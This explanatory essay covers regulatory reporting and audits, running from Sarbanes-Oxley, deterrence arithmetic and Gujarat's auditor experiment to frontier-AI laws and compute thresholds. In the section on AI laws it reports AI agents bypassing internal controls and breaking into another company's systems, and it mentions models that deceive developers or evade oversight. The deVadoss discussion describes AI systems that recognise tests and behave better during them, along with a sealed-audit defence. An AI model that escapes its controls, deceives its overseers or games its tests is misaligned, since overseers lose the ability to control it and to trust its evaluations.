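The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, is close to an experiment on Power's thesis. It requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that one employee approves a payment and another makes it. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to report on those controls, though most public companies are now exempt from that requirement.

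The legal scholar Lawrence Cunningham told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that sound controls are neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate accounts. His testimony, *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), cites Power and similarly argues that companies now design controls to be easy to audit. Auditors who must document every control have less time for the difficult accounting judgements that lead to errors.

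Cunningham's best evidence concerns restatements, in which a company withdraws and corrects accounts it has already published. From 2013 to 2022, depending on the year, only 8 to 26 per cent of the control reports issued before a serious restatement mentioned any of the problems behind it. Of the reports issued afterwards, usually 50 to 60 per cent did, and he compares the reports to post-mortems.

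Control reports that miss most problems can still be informative. Suppose they mention a given problem at 16 per cent of companies that later restate because of it, and at 4 per cent of companies that never do. Finding the problem in a company's report should then quadruple the estimated odds that the company will restate. The usefulness of the reports can't be judged without the second percentage, which Cunningham's figures do not include.

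He also argues that persistent restatements show the Act has not materially reduced errors, but his own figures fit this poorly. Restatements fell 73 per cent, from a peak of 1,788 in 2006 to 479 in 2024, while the number of public companies has fallen by a little under 40 per cent since the Act. The early surge may partly reflect auditors finding old mistakes, as Congress intended.

A low count of discovered failures may mean that few occurred or that few were discovered. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that such administrations absorb failures internally before the public sees them. They may also have fewer failures, and a correlation in public records can't separate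 the two explanations.

Peter Iliev found a more favourable result for control audits in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010). The rule applied to companies above a certain size, so he compared companies just above the threshold with those just below it, which should otherwise have been similar. The companies subject to the rule reported lower *accruals*, the entries for income earned but not yet received and similar items. Managers who want to overstate profits often do so through accruals, because these depend on judgement. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2008) found that accrual quality improved after companies repaired a weakness in their controls.

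Cunningham reports both findings and concedes that the Act may have had its greatest success here, mainly in the early years. Iliev's comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than a national count of restatements, but it applies only to small companies near the line and does not show whether the benefit justified the expense. Cunningham puts the average cost of compliance at about $1 million a year even for smaller companies, and he was supporting a bill to exempt more of them. The evidence suggests that audits of controls improved accounts somewhat but were a poor way to predict which accounts were wrong.

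### How much it costs to move the record alone

Defenders of official records can accept nearly all of this and still reject the pessimistic conclusion. They argue that how far a record drifts depends on how hard it is to change the record without changing what it stands for.

A small model makes the claim precise. Suppose a plant earns b for each point on its safety score. It can gain w points by real improvements or d points by falsification, and with either method each further point costs more than the last. Let the cost of the next real point be k·w and the cost of the next false one m·d, where m includes the risk of punishment. The plant uses each method until the next point costs as much as it earns, so

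w = b/k and d = b/m

and the false share of the total gain is k/(k + m). If b is 18, k is 1 and m is 9, the plant gains 18 real points and 2 false ones, so a tenth of the gain is false. If faking is as cheap as improving, with m also equal to 1, half of it is. Doubling the reward doubles both kinds of points and leaves the share unchanged, so in this model higher stakes produce more lying *and* more safety. The regulator's best lever is m, which it can raise with audits and penalties, or by changing who pays the auditor, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did.

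The cases above fall roughly into place on this scale, from the cheapest record to move to the most expensive.

| Record | How to move it without moving the state | What that costs | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative costs on a tax return in Ecuador | Enter a larger figure | Almost nothing unless an auditor visits | Costs absorbed 96 cents of each added dollar of revenue |
| A bank's estimate of its own risk | Prefer a model that gives lower estimates | Little, since defaults come years later | Estimates 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low |
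| Air readings that a city reports itself | Write 99 for 103 | Little, for changes of a few points | Suspicious pattern in about half of cities |
| An audited report on internal controls | Produce documents and leave hard judgements alone | Substantial fees and staff time | Few early warnings, but somewhat better accounts |
| A laboratory test of a car | Write software that recognises the test | Skilled engineering once, then almost nothing per car | Up to 35 times the limit on the road |
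| Revenue that customers have already reported | Persuade the customers to change their records | High, if the authority follows up | Companies that raised revenue closed 93 per cent of the gap |

This ranking is a judgement, because nobody has measured on a common scale how hard each record is to distort. Calling a record hard to distort only because it was not distorted would be circular, so a regulator has to judge the difficulty from features it can see in advance. It can ask whether someone with an opposite interest keeps a record of the same fact, how soon the truth will come out, and whether the regulated party can predict when and how the measurement will be made. Volkswagen's engineers knew the laboratory test in detail, which is why emissions measured on the road in California were so damaging to the company.

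Ecuador fits the scale best, because the same companies made one line of the same form more accurate and used another to cancel the effect. It also shows that a return is only as hard to falsify as the easiest line that affects the result. Carrillo and colleagues suggest limiting deductions to costs that the authority can verify, and point to research on when a tax on turnover may work better than a tax on profit. A turnover tax would give the authority more truthful returns, but turnover is further from what it wanted to tax. A grocer with sales of 1,000 and costs of 950 would pay the same turnover tax as a consultant with sales of 1,000 and costs of 200.

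The forests don't fit on the scale. An official who wanted to report more timber for sale had to produce it, so by this measure the record was excellent. The damage came from how the foresters produced the timber, and making the figures harder to falsify would not have saved the second crop.

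## Whether audits and penalties can make reports honest

Even when firms want to falsify their reports, a regulator can try to deter them by checking some reports and punishing the lies it finds. If this works, the reports it doesn't check can also be true. People who want regulators to have an accurate picture depend on this deterrence, because no regulator can afford to check everything, but people who expect records to drift from the truth doubt that it works.

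### How large the fine has to be

Suppose a plant gains g by filing a false report. An auditor checks the report with probability p and, if it is false, notices with probability d. The plant then pays a fine, F. A plant that cares only about money will report honestly if the fine it can expect is at least as large as the gain:

p · d · F ≥ g

If lying brings a gain of 100, auditors check 20 per cent of reports and they notice 80 per cent of the lies in those reports, the chance of catching a liar is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The fine must be at least 100/0.16, or 625, to offset the expected gain from lying.

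A smaller fine is enough if the regulator also takes back the gain. The liar then keeps the 100 only when it escapes, which happens 84 per cent of the time, so the lie is worth 84 before the fine. Dividing 84 by 0.16 gives 525. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, use a condition of this kind for AI agents that negotiate with each other, and they include the cost of preparing each report. If an honest report costs the plant 8 more to prepare than a false one, the fine has to rise from 525 to 575. (Their final condition gives this cost the wrong sign, but the payoffs they start from are correct.)

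| Share of reports audited | Share of lies noticed in an audit | Fine needed if the liar keeps the gain | Fine needed if the regulator takes it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 80 per cent | 625 | 525 |
| 20 per cent | 40 per cent | 1,250 | 1,150 |
| 5 per cent | 80 per cent | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| 100 per cent | 80 per cent | 125 | 25 |

Careless audits weaken deterrence as much as skipped ones. If auditors catch half as many lies, the expected fine for lying halves, just as it would if they audited half as many reports.

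Some penalties are large multiples of the gain from cheating. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, mention that China's export-control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. If the whole turnover were gain, catching one such exporter in five at the lower fine, or one in ten at the higher, would remove the expected gain. Virginia makes drivers who evade a toll pay the toll plus up to $100, so at the maximum penalty, catching one evader in 26 would remove the expected gain from evading a $4 toll.

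A large fine may not deter a company that can't pay it. A company with assets of 400 and a 16 per cent chance of being caught expects to lose at most 64, so it will lie for a gain of 100 however large the fine. Auditors also accuse honest companies by mistake. If they audit a fifth of reports and wrongly find a lie in a tenth of the honest ones they check, honesty reduces the chance of a fine in an audit only from 80 per cent to 10 per cent. To deter a lie that gains 100, the fine then has to be 100/(0.2 × 0.7), or about 714, and an honest company can expect to pay about 14 per report in fines it doesn't deserve.

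### Paying to find out

Economists call this problem *costly state verification*, after Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In Townsend's model, an investor funds a project, and only the project's owner can see what it earns unless the investor pays for an inspection.

Suppose the project is equally likely to earn 60, 130 or 200, and an inspection costs 10. If the investor asked for half of whatever the owner reported, the owner would always report 60. The investor can solve this by asking for a fixed payment of, say, 120. If the owner pays, the investor does not inspect. If the owner claims to be unable to pay, the investor inspects the project and takes all the earnings. An owner who earned 130 or 200 would lose all of it by making that claim, so the owner makes it only when it is true, and the investor pays for an inspection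 one time in three. An ordinary loan works in much the same way, with bankruptcy as the inspection.

All unchecked reports must carry the same payment, because otherwise everyone would file the one with the lowest payment. A tax authority could accept any return from a taxpayer who pays a standard amount and examine the returns of those who claim to owe less. Townsend also showed that inspecting such claims at random can be cheaper than inspecting all of them.

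Once the contract makes owners report honestly, however, the investor is tempted to skip the inspections it requires. An owner who reports 60 is telling the truth, so the inspection costs 10 and uncovers nothing. But if owners learn that the investor has stopped inspecting, they will all claim 60.

A regulator also has an incentive to skip audits when few reports are false. Suppose an audit costs it 10, and its only benefit from catching a liar is the 100 it recovers. If auditors notice 80 per cent of lies, an audit is worthwhile only when at least 12.5 per cent of reports are false (0.125 × 0.8 × 100 = 10). Below that rate, officials have better uses for their time, so they audit less and lying becomes more attractive. In equilibrium, 12.5 per cent of reports are false and, with a fine of 525, officials audit 20 per cent of all reports.

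With the fine raised to 1,150, officials need to audit only 10 per cent of reports to make lying unprofitable, so the regulator spends less on audits. But 12.5 per cent of reports are still false, because that share depends only on what an audit costs and what it recovers.

To do better, a regulator has to commit in advance to audits that will look wasteful when they are due. A law could set the share of reports that officials must audit, or a separate agency could have auditing as its only job.

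### The best audit policy when people choose how to lie

Das and colleagues assume that the regulator can make such a commitment. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. In their model, each applicant belongs to a category that determines the payment due, but can claim to belong to any other. The agency announces how likely it is to audit each kind of claim, and an audit always exposes a false one. If applicants could settle into several patterns of lying, the agency has to plan for the worst of them.

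Applicants tell the truth if their honest payment is higher than the most a lie would bring after the expected penalty. If it is lower, they make whichever false claim pays best after that penalty. The people who are due the least are therefore the hardest to keep honest.

The main result is a fast way to calculate an audit policy that comes within any chosen margin of the best one. The margin is necessary because a best policy may not exist. In one example, half the applicants are due 1 and half are due 2, and anyone caught falsely claiming 2 pays a penalty of 4. If the agency audits a share p of the higher claims, a false claim yields 2 − 4p on average, which is less than the honest payment of 1 when p is above a quarter.

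If the agency audits exactly a quarter of the higher claims, applicants who are due 1 do equally well by lying or telling the truth. In the worst case they all lie, and the agency's payoff is 0.25. If it audits slightly more than a quarter, they all tell the truth, and its payoff rises to almost 1.875. The agency should therefore audit slightly more than a quarter, though no rate is exactly optimal, because one even closer to a quarter would always give a slightly higher payoff. With everyone honest, the agency would get 2 if it secretly stopped auditing, so it still has an incentive to stop.

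Das and colleagues also show that higher penalties and cheaper audits never leave the agency worse off. If the agency pays for each audit separately, it gains nothing by waiting to see the mix of claims before deciding how many to audit, as long as penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments.

A fixed audit budget can sustain either general honesty or general lying, because each claim for the higher payment is less likely to be audited when more people make one. Suppose 100 people apply in the same example and the agency can afford 20 audits. If everyone is honest, 50 people claim the higher payment and each faces a 40 per cent chance of an audit, so honesty is the better choice. If all 100 claim it, the chance falls to 20 per cent and lying is the better choice. Under Das and colleagues' formula, the agency needs more than 25 audits to rule out general lying, though 13 would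 be enough to keep an honest population honest. The agency therefore has a reason not to cut its audit budget just because recent audits have found little.

### Small exaggerations

These models treat a report as either true or false, but many reports can be slightly wrong. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) considers a company that wants a regulator to certify an AI system. The company declares what mix of tasks the system will face, and an auditor tests the system on that mix.

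Suppose a bank's system gets 1 per cent of questions about balances wrong and 9 per cent of questions about disputed payments. Customers ask both kinds equally often, so the true failure rate is 5 per cent. If the bank declares that 80 per cent of questions will be about balances, the auditor will measure a failure rate of about 2.6 per cent.

Companies that host the system can log the questions it receives, so the regulator can later compare the declared mix with the real one. deVadoss proposes a penalty that grows with the square of the gap. Suppose each percentage point of exaggeration is worth 1 to the bank, because it improves the chance of certification, and the penalty for a gap of s points is 0.05 × s². The bank does best with a gap of 10 points, where it gains 10 and loses 5. Doubling the penalty reduces the best gap to 5 points, but no finite penalty of this form reduces it to zero,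 because the gain from a small enough exaggeration always exceeds the penalty.

deVadoss proves a general upper limit on the extra failures a company can hide. The limit halves each time the regulator quadruples the penalty. The regulator gets "a bound on unsupported transfer, not a guarantee of honesty", where "unsupported transfer" means relying on a test result in conditions the test did not cover.

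A simulation of 500 invented cases suggests that a strong penalty may keep wrong certifications rare even if some companies still exaggerate. With no penalty, the company declared the true mix in only 2 per cent of cases, and systems over the failure limit had a 46 per cent chance of certification. With a strong penalty, 12 per cent of companies still exaggerated, but the chance of a wrong certification fell to 0.21 per cent, compared with 0.20 per cent if every company had been honest. The simulation used no real AI systems, so it shows only how the penalty works under the simulation's assumptions.

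A fixed fine for any discrepancy, as in the first formula, could deter small lies too. But it would also punish companies that forecast honestly, because customers' questions vary from month to month.

deVadoss also deals with systems that behave better in tests, as Volkswagen's cars did. The auditor picks at random, before the system starts work, which of its real tasks to check. The auditor then publishes a coded version of the list, which nobody can read until the auditor reveals it and which the auditor can't change. Suppose a system fails on 6 per cent of its tasks when the limit is 5 per cent. If it can recognise every test and fails 60 per cent less often in tests, it has a 74 per cent chance of passing an ordinary audit of 400 tasks. With a sealed list, the chance is 0.2 per cent. The method needs someone independent to judge afterwards whether each checked task was a failure.

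### Letting firms sort themselves

A regulator may not need a report if it can make bad firms stay away. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a regulator that charges AI providers a fee to enter a market and limits their earnings based on a test. Suppose the fee is 10, and a provider can earn 30 if it passes and nothing if it fails. A provider that knows its product is poor, and has a one-in-four chance of passing by luck, expects to earn 7.5 and stays out, while one with a good product and a three-in-four chance expects to earn 22.5 and enters.

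Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can achieve perfect sorting only if no mixture of products that break the rule would satisfy it. A rule that requires more than 65 per cent accuracy for both men and women fails this condition. One model might be right 90 per cent of the time for men and 50 per cent for women, and another the reverse. Both break the rule, but a provider that chose between them at random for each customer would reach 70 per cent for both groups and satisfy it without improving either model.

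### Who pays the auditor

All these calculations assume that the auditor is honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, regulators, auditors and factory owners agreed that environmental audits were unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, conducted with the state's pollution regulator, to change the audits.

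Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

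The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen.
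- In the second year, they paid auditors for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, engineers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, with 73 per cent in the narrow band just below it. The engineers found only 41 per cent within the limit.

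| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Back-checks that auditors knew about | None | 20 per cent of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the fall cannot be explained by the new system attracting more honest people. Some lying continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

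The plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

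The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off power and water in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. The new system had raised the chance of detection in the deterrence formula, but the penalty, F, was large only for the worst polluters.

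Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that it had a separate effect, but no randomly chosen group of auditors went without it in the second year. The changes probably also depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and back-checks would do less if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor.

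The result shows that professional standards and the threat of losing a certificate weren't enough to keep auditors honest while plants chose and paid them. It doesn't prove that central payment alone would be enough. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the new system's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, though the benefits depend on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

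### Employers, customers and suppliers as witnesses

Regulators can also get honest reports by asking someone who already knows the fact and has no reason to hide it. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) tested this in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters warning of an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

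Danish employers and banks report most income directly to the tax authority. Audits described in a 2010 working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* showed that taxpayers had evaded tax on 0.3 per cent of the income that third parties reported and 37 per cent of the income that only the taxpayers reported. Since third parties reported 95 per cent of all income, taxpayers evaded tax on about 2 per cent of income overall (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 37 = 2.1).

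The 37 per cent suggests that most Danes have little opportunity to cheat on their taxes, though the 2 per cent alone might make them look unusually honest. People with businesses may differ from employees in other ways, but the experiment supports the same explanation. Earlier audits and warning letters led people to report more of the income that only they knew about, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was almost nothing to correct.

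The 0.3 per cent figure is probably too low. If an employer pays part of a wage in cash and neither the employer nor the worker reports it, their filings will agree, and even a thorough audit may miss the cash.

Pomeranz's study of value-added tax in Chile used two randomised experiments to show how audits and third-party records work together. In one, the tax authority sent letters warning of closer monitoring to firms chosen at random from more than 400,000. The letters had less effect on reported sales to other firms, which leave a trail of invoices, than on reported sales to consumers, which don't. This suggests that the invoices were already preventing some evasion.

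In the other, the authority told some firms suspected of evasion that it would audit them. Their suppliers then paid more tax, but their business customers did not. A firm that expects an audit has to ask its suppliers for genuine invoices, so one announced audit can make several other firms' returns more accurate.

As the ignored notices in Ecuador showed, such records do much less when firms don't expect the authority to act on them.

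### How much of the truth was enough

In Gujarat, engineers repeated a fifth of the readings at half of the plants. The regulator never had an accurate picture of the whole industry, yet most of the false reports stopped. Regulators can therefore get fairly honest reports with accurate information about only a sample, provided it comes from a source the reporter doesn't control. The old audits covered far more readings but were much less useful, because the plants controlled the auditors.

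This requires less than the accurate-picture view does, but someone still has to measure the sample correctly and soon enough. The typical back-check took place ten days after the audit, when the plant was probably running much as before. An engineer who arrived a year later could not have shown that the original reading was false. When a fact leaves no trace, a regulator needs a witness who was there at the time, such as a buyer who keeps the invoice.

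The pessimists are right that if the new system had lasted, the plants would have had reason to win over the engineers too. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors. The regulator would then need to check the back-checkers, but the extra work would be limited because each layer of checks can be much smaller than the one below it. The back-checks covered a fifth of the original readings, so a second team could repeat a fifth of the back-checks by measuring only 4 per cent of the original readings.

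## What AI laws ask developers to report

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have to report to governments too. Almost none of these reports undergo checks like Gujarat's back-checks. California was the first US state to pass such a law, mainly to gather evidence before deciding what else to require.

### What California receives

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A year later he signed a less demanding bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter law whose requirements companies can fill in as they work out good practice. SB 53 left out the third-party audits required by SB 1047, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive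 Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can build on) with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If such a developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer counts as a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold very little does not have these extra duties, however capable its model is.

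National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes four kinds of report:

- Large developers publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and review it every year. The law defines these roughly as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.
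- Before releasing a new frontier model, developers publish a transparency report on it. Large developers have to include the results of their risk assessments.
- All frontier developers report "critical safety incidents" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Large developers send the same office a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company, normally every three months.

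The public can read the first two, apart from passages the developer removes to protect trade secrets or security. Only officials receive the last two. A large developer that fails to report or makes a materially false statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Employees who work on critical safety risks can sue if the company punishes them for raising concerns, so the state may also learn from them what happens inside the company.

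SB 53 leaves much of the measuring rule (h in the first section's notation) to the developer. Brookings lists topics a framework has to cover, such as internal governance and the security of unreleased models, but the law doesn't prescribe a test. One company might measure how much its model helps biology students plan a dangerous experiment, while another asks three experts for their opinions. Even if both reported honestly, officials would have no way to compare the results.

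The definition of an incident includes a loss of control over a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. In July 2026, according to CNA, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, so the break-in would not meet that condition. A separate clause covers models that deceive their own developer to get around safety controls, but it is unclear whether a break-in like this would qualify. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) describes an order of 18 September in which Newsom asked experts to consider adding such events to the definition.

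### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have followed California. All three states' laws require frontier developers to report certain incidents and require the largest developers to publish a safety framework (LaRoche 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, the most recent of the three, also requires an annual independent audit.

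The EU AI Act covers all general-purpose models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act has no revenue test. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the extra duties. Developers that don't sign it have to show by other means that they comply.

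| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Revenue over $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million and high training compute | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ |
| What they file | Framework, transparency reports, incidents, internal-use summaries | Framework, incidents | Framework, incidents, audit | Notice of crossing the line, technical documents, framework, model reports, incidents |
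| Who receives incident reports, and how fast | Office of Emergency Services, in 15 days or 24 hours | Department of Financial Services, in 72 hours | State authorities | EU AI Office, in 2 to 15 days under the code |
| What is public | Framework, transparency reports | Framework | Framework | Summary of training data, and some summaries of safety documents |
| Who may verify | Accredited outsiders, if the developer hires them | A new state oversight office | An independent auditor, every year | The AI Office, and outside evaluators under the code |

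The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers of inspection. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. The EU's code of practice also asks developers to bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified one.

LaRoche points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. Logs are the only record of what a model did during an incident, so if the developer deletes them before an official asks for them, nobody can check the developer's account.

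### Who may check a filing in California

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that begin to establish AI auditing as a profession in California, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register from 2029. SB 813 lets the state accredit "independent verification organizations", a higher, optional status. Neither law requires developers to be audited, though an audit may help them limit their legal liability.

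Registered auditors can't review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement, and they have to keep their reports for ten years. But the company under audit still hires them, as companies did in Gujarat's old audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, acknowledges this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

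Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports deadlines of May 2027 for the criteria that verification organisations must meet and December 2027 for key work on the register.

### What Washington can see

No federal law generally requires a developer to disclose dangerous behaviour found in testing. CNA notes that public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material to investors, and that all states require notice when certain personal data leaks. If a company discovers its model trying to evade oversight, but no data leaks and investors are unaffected, it may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

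The federal government has instead asked for early access to models. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may submit a model for review up to 30 days before release. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to design classified tests, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

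Under the White House's framework for reviewing models, officials could learn more than they would from any filing, because they would examine the model itself. Outsiders will learn very little from it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that the White House intends to keep the framework secret, including what brings a model under review. She compares this with export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that required a licence but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could then work out their obligations without learning how officials would test their products.

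The reviews are officially voluntary, but in the same month the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from the public. De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that an accord Trump signed with six technology chiefs in September is also voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external audits.

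The FRONTIER Act would turn some of this into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license the outside assessors, and the commerce secretary could suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

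The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). By then, Trahan was rewriting it to require more incident reports and to override only weaker state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

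### How to count training operations

Except under the secret federal framework, a developer's duties depend mainly on how many arithmetic operations it used to train its model. An operation is a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow two ways of estimating the total.

The first starts from the model. For the most common design, in which every part of the model works on every piece of text,

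C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes

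6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

The second method starts from the hardware. Suppose the developer ran 10,000 chips for 26 days, or about 2.25 million seconds, and the chips averaged 40 per cent of their maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each. The total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.25 million, which also comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

This model is just below the EU's threshold. But developers usually train a model further after this first stage, for example by rewarding it for correct answers, and both the EU and California count that training. If the further training takes another 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the EU presumes the model poses systemic risk. The model would need about nine times that total to reach California's threshold.

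The guidelines call for estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. That is precise enough for most models, but a developer whose honest estimate is 9 × 10²⁴ can't be sure whether its model is above the threshold.

### Where the two numbers came from

Lawmakers based both thresholds on the models of 2023. When EU negotiators agreed the AI Act that December, the Commission said 10²⁵ would cover the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The higher figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above 10²⁶. No publicly known model had reached that level, so the order targeted the next generation. Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California and New York adopted the number.

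Both thresholds are proxies that separate a few very large training runs from thousands of smaller ones. When they were set, nobody had found that models become dangerous at either figure.

The EU lets a developer contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. With that notice, it can argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. For example, a company that used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that only transcribes speech could submit test results showing that the model can do nothing else. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the presumption stands.

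The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results and number of users. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can therefore correct errors in both directions, but it has to find dangerous models below the threshold itself because developers have no reason to report them. SB 53 has no comparable procedure, so a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model in California even if it only transcribes speech.

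### The case for counting computation

A regulator can't measure what a model can do before it exists, but the developer knows roughly how large the training run will be because it has to reserve chips and electricity months ahead. Duties based on that size can therefore begin before anyone uses the model.

Outsiders can also see traces of large training runs. Ansari (2026) reviews the evidence in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. These bills are third-party reports, like a Danish employer's report of wages. In cooperative settings, software has also recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic.

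So far, governments have made little use of these records. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Billing records also cover only one cloud company at a time, and they don't cover developers that train in their own data centres, where no separate cloud company can confirm the developer's figures. Tamper-resistant meters on the chips might solve this, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

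*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after his veto, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advises lawmakers to decide first what a threshold is for, and to keep the power to change both the number and what it measures. The Commission can itself amend the EU's threshold, while in California a state department can recommend changes but the legislature has to make them.

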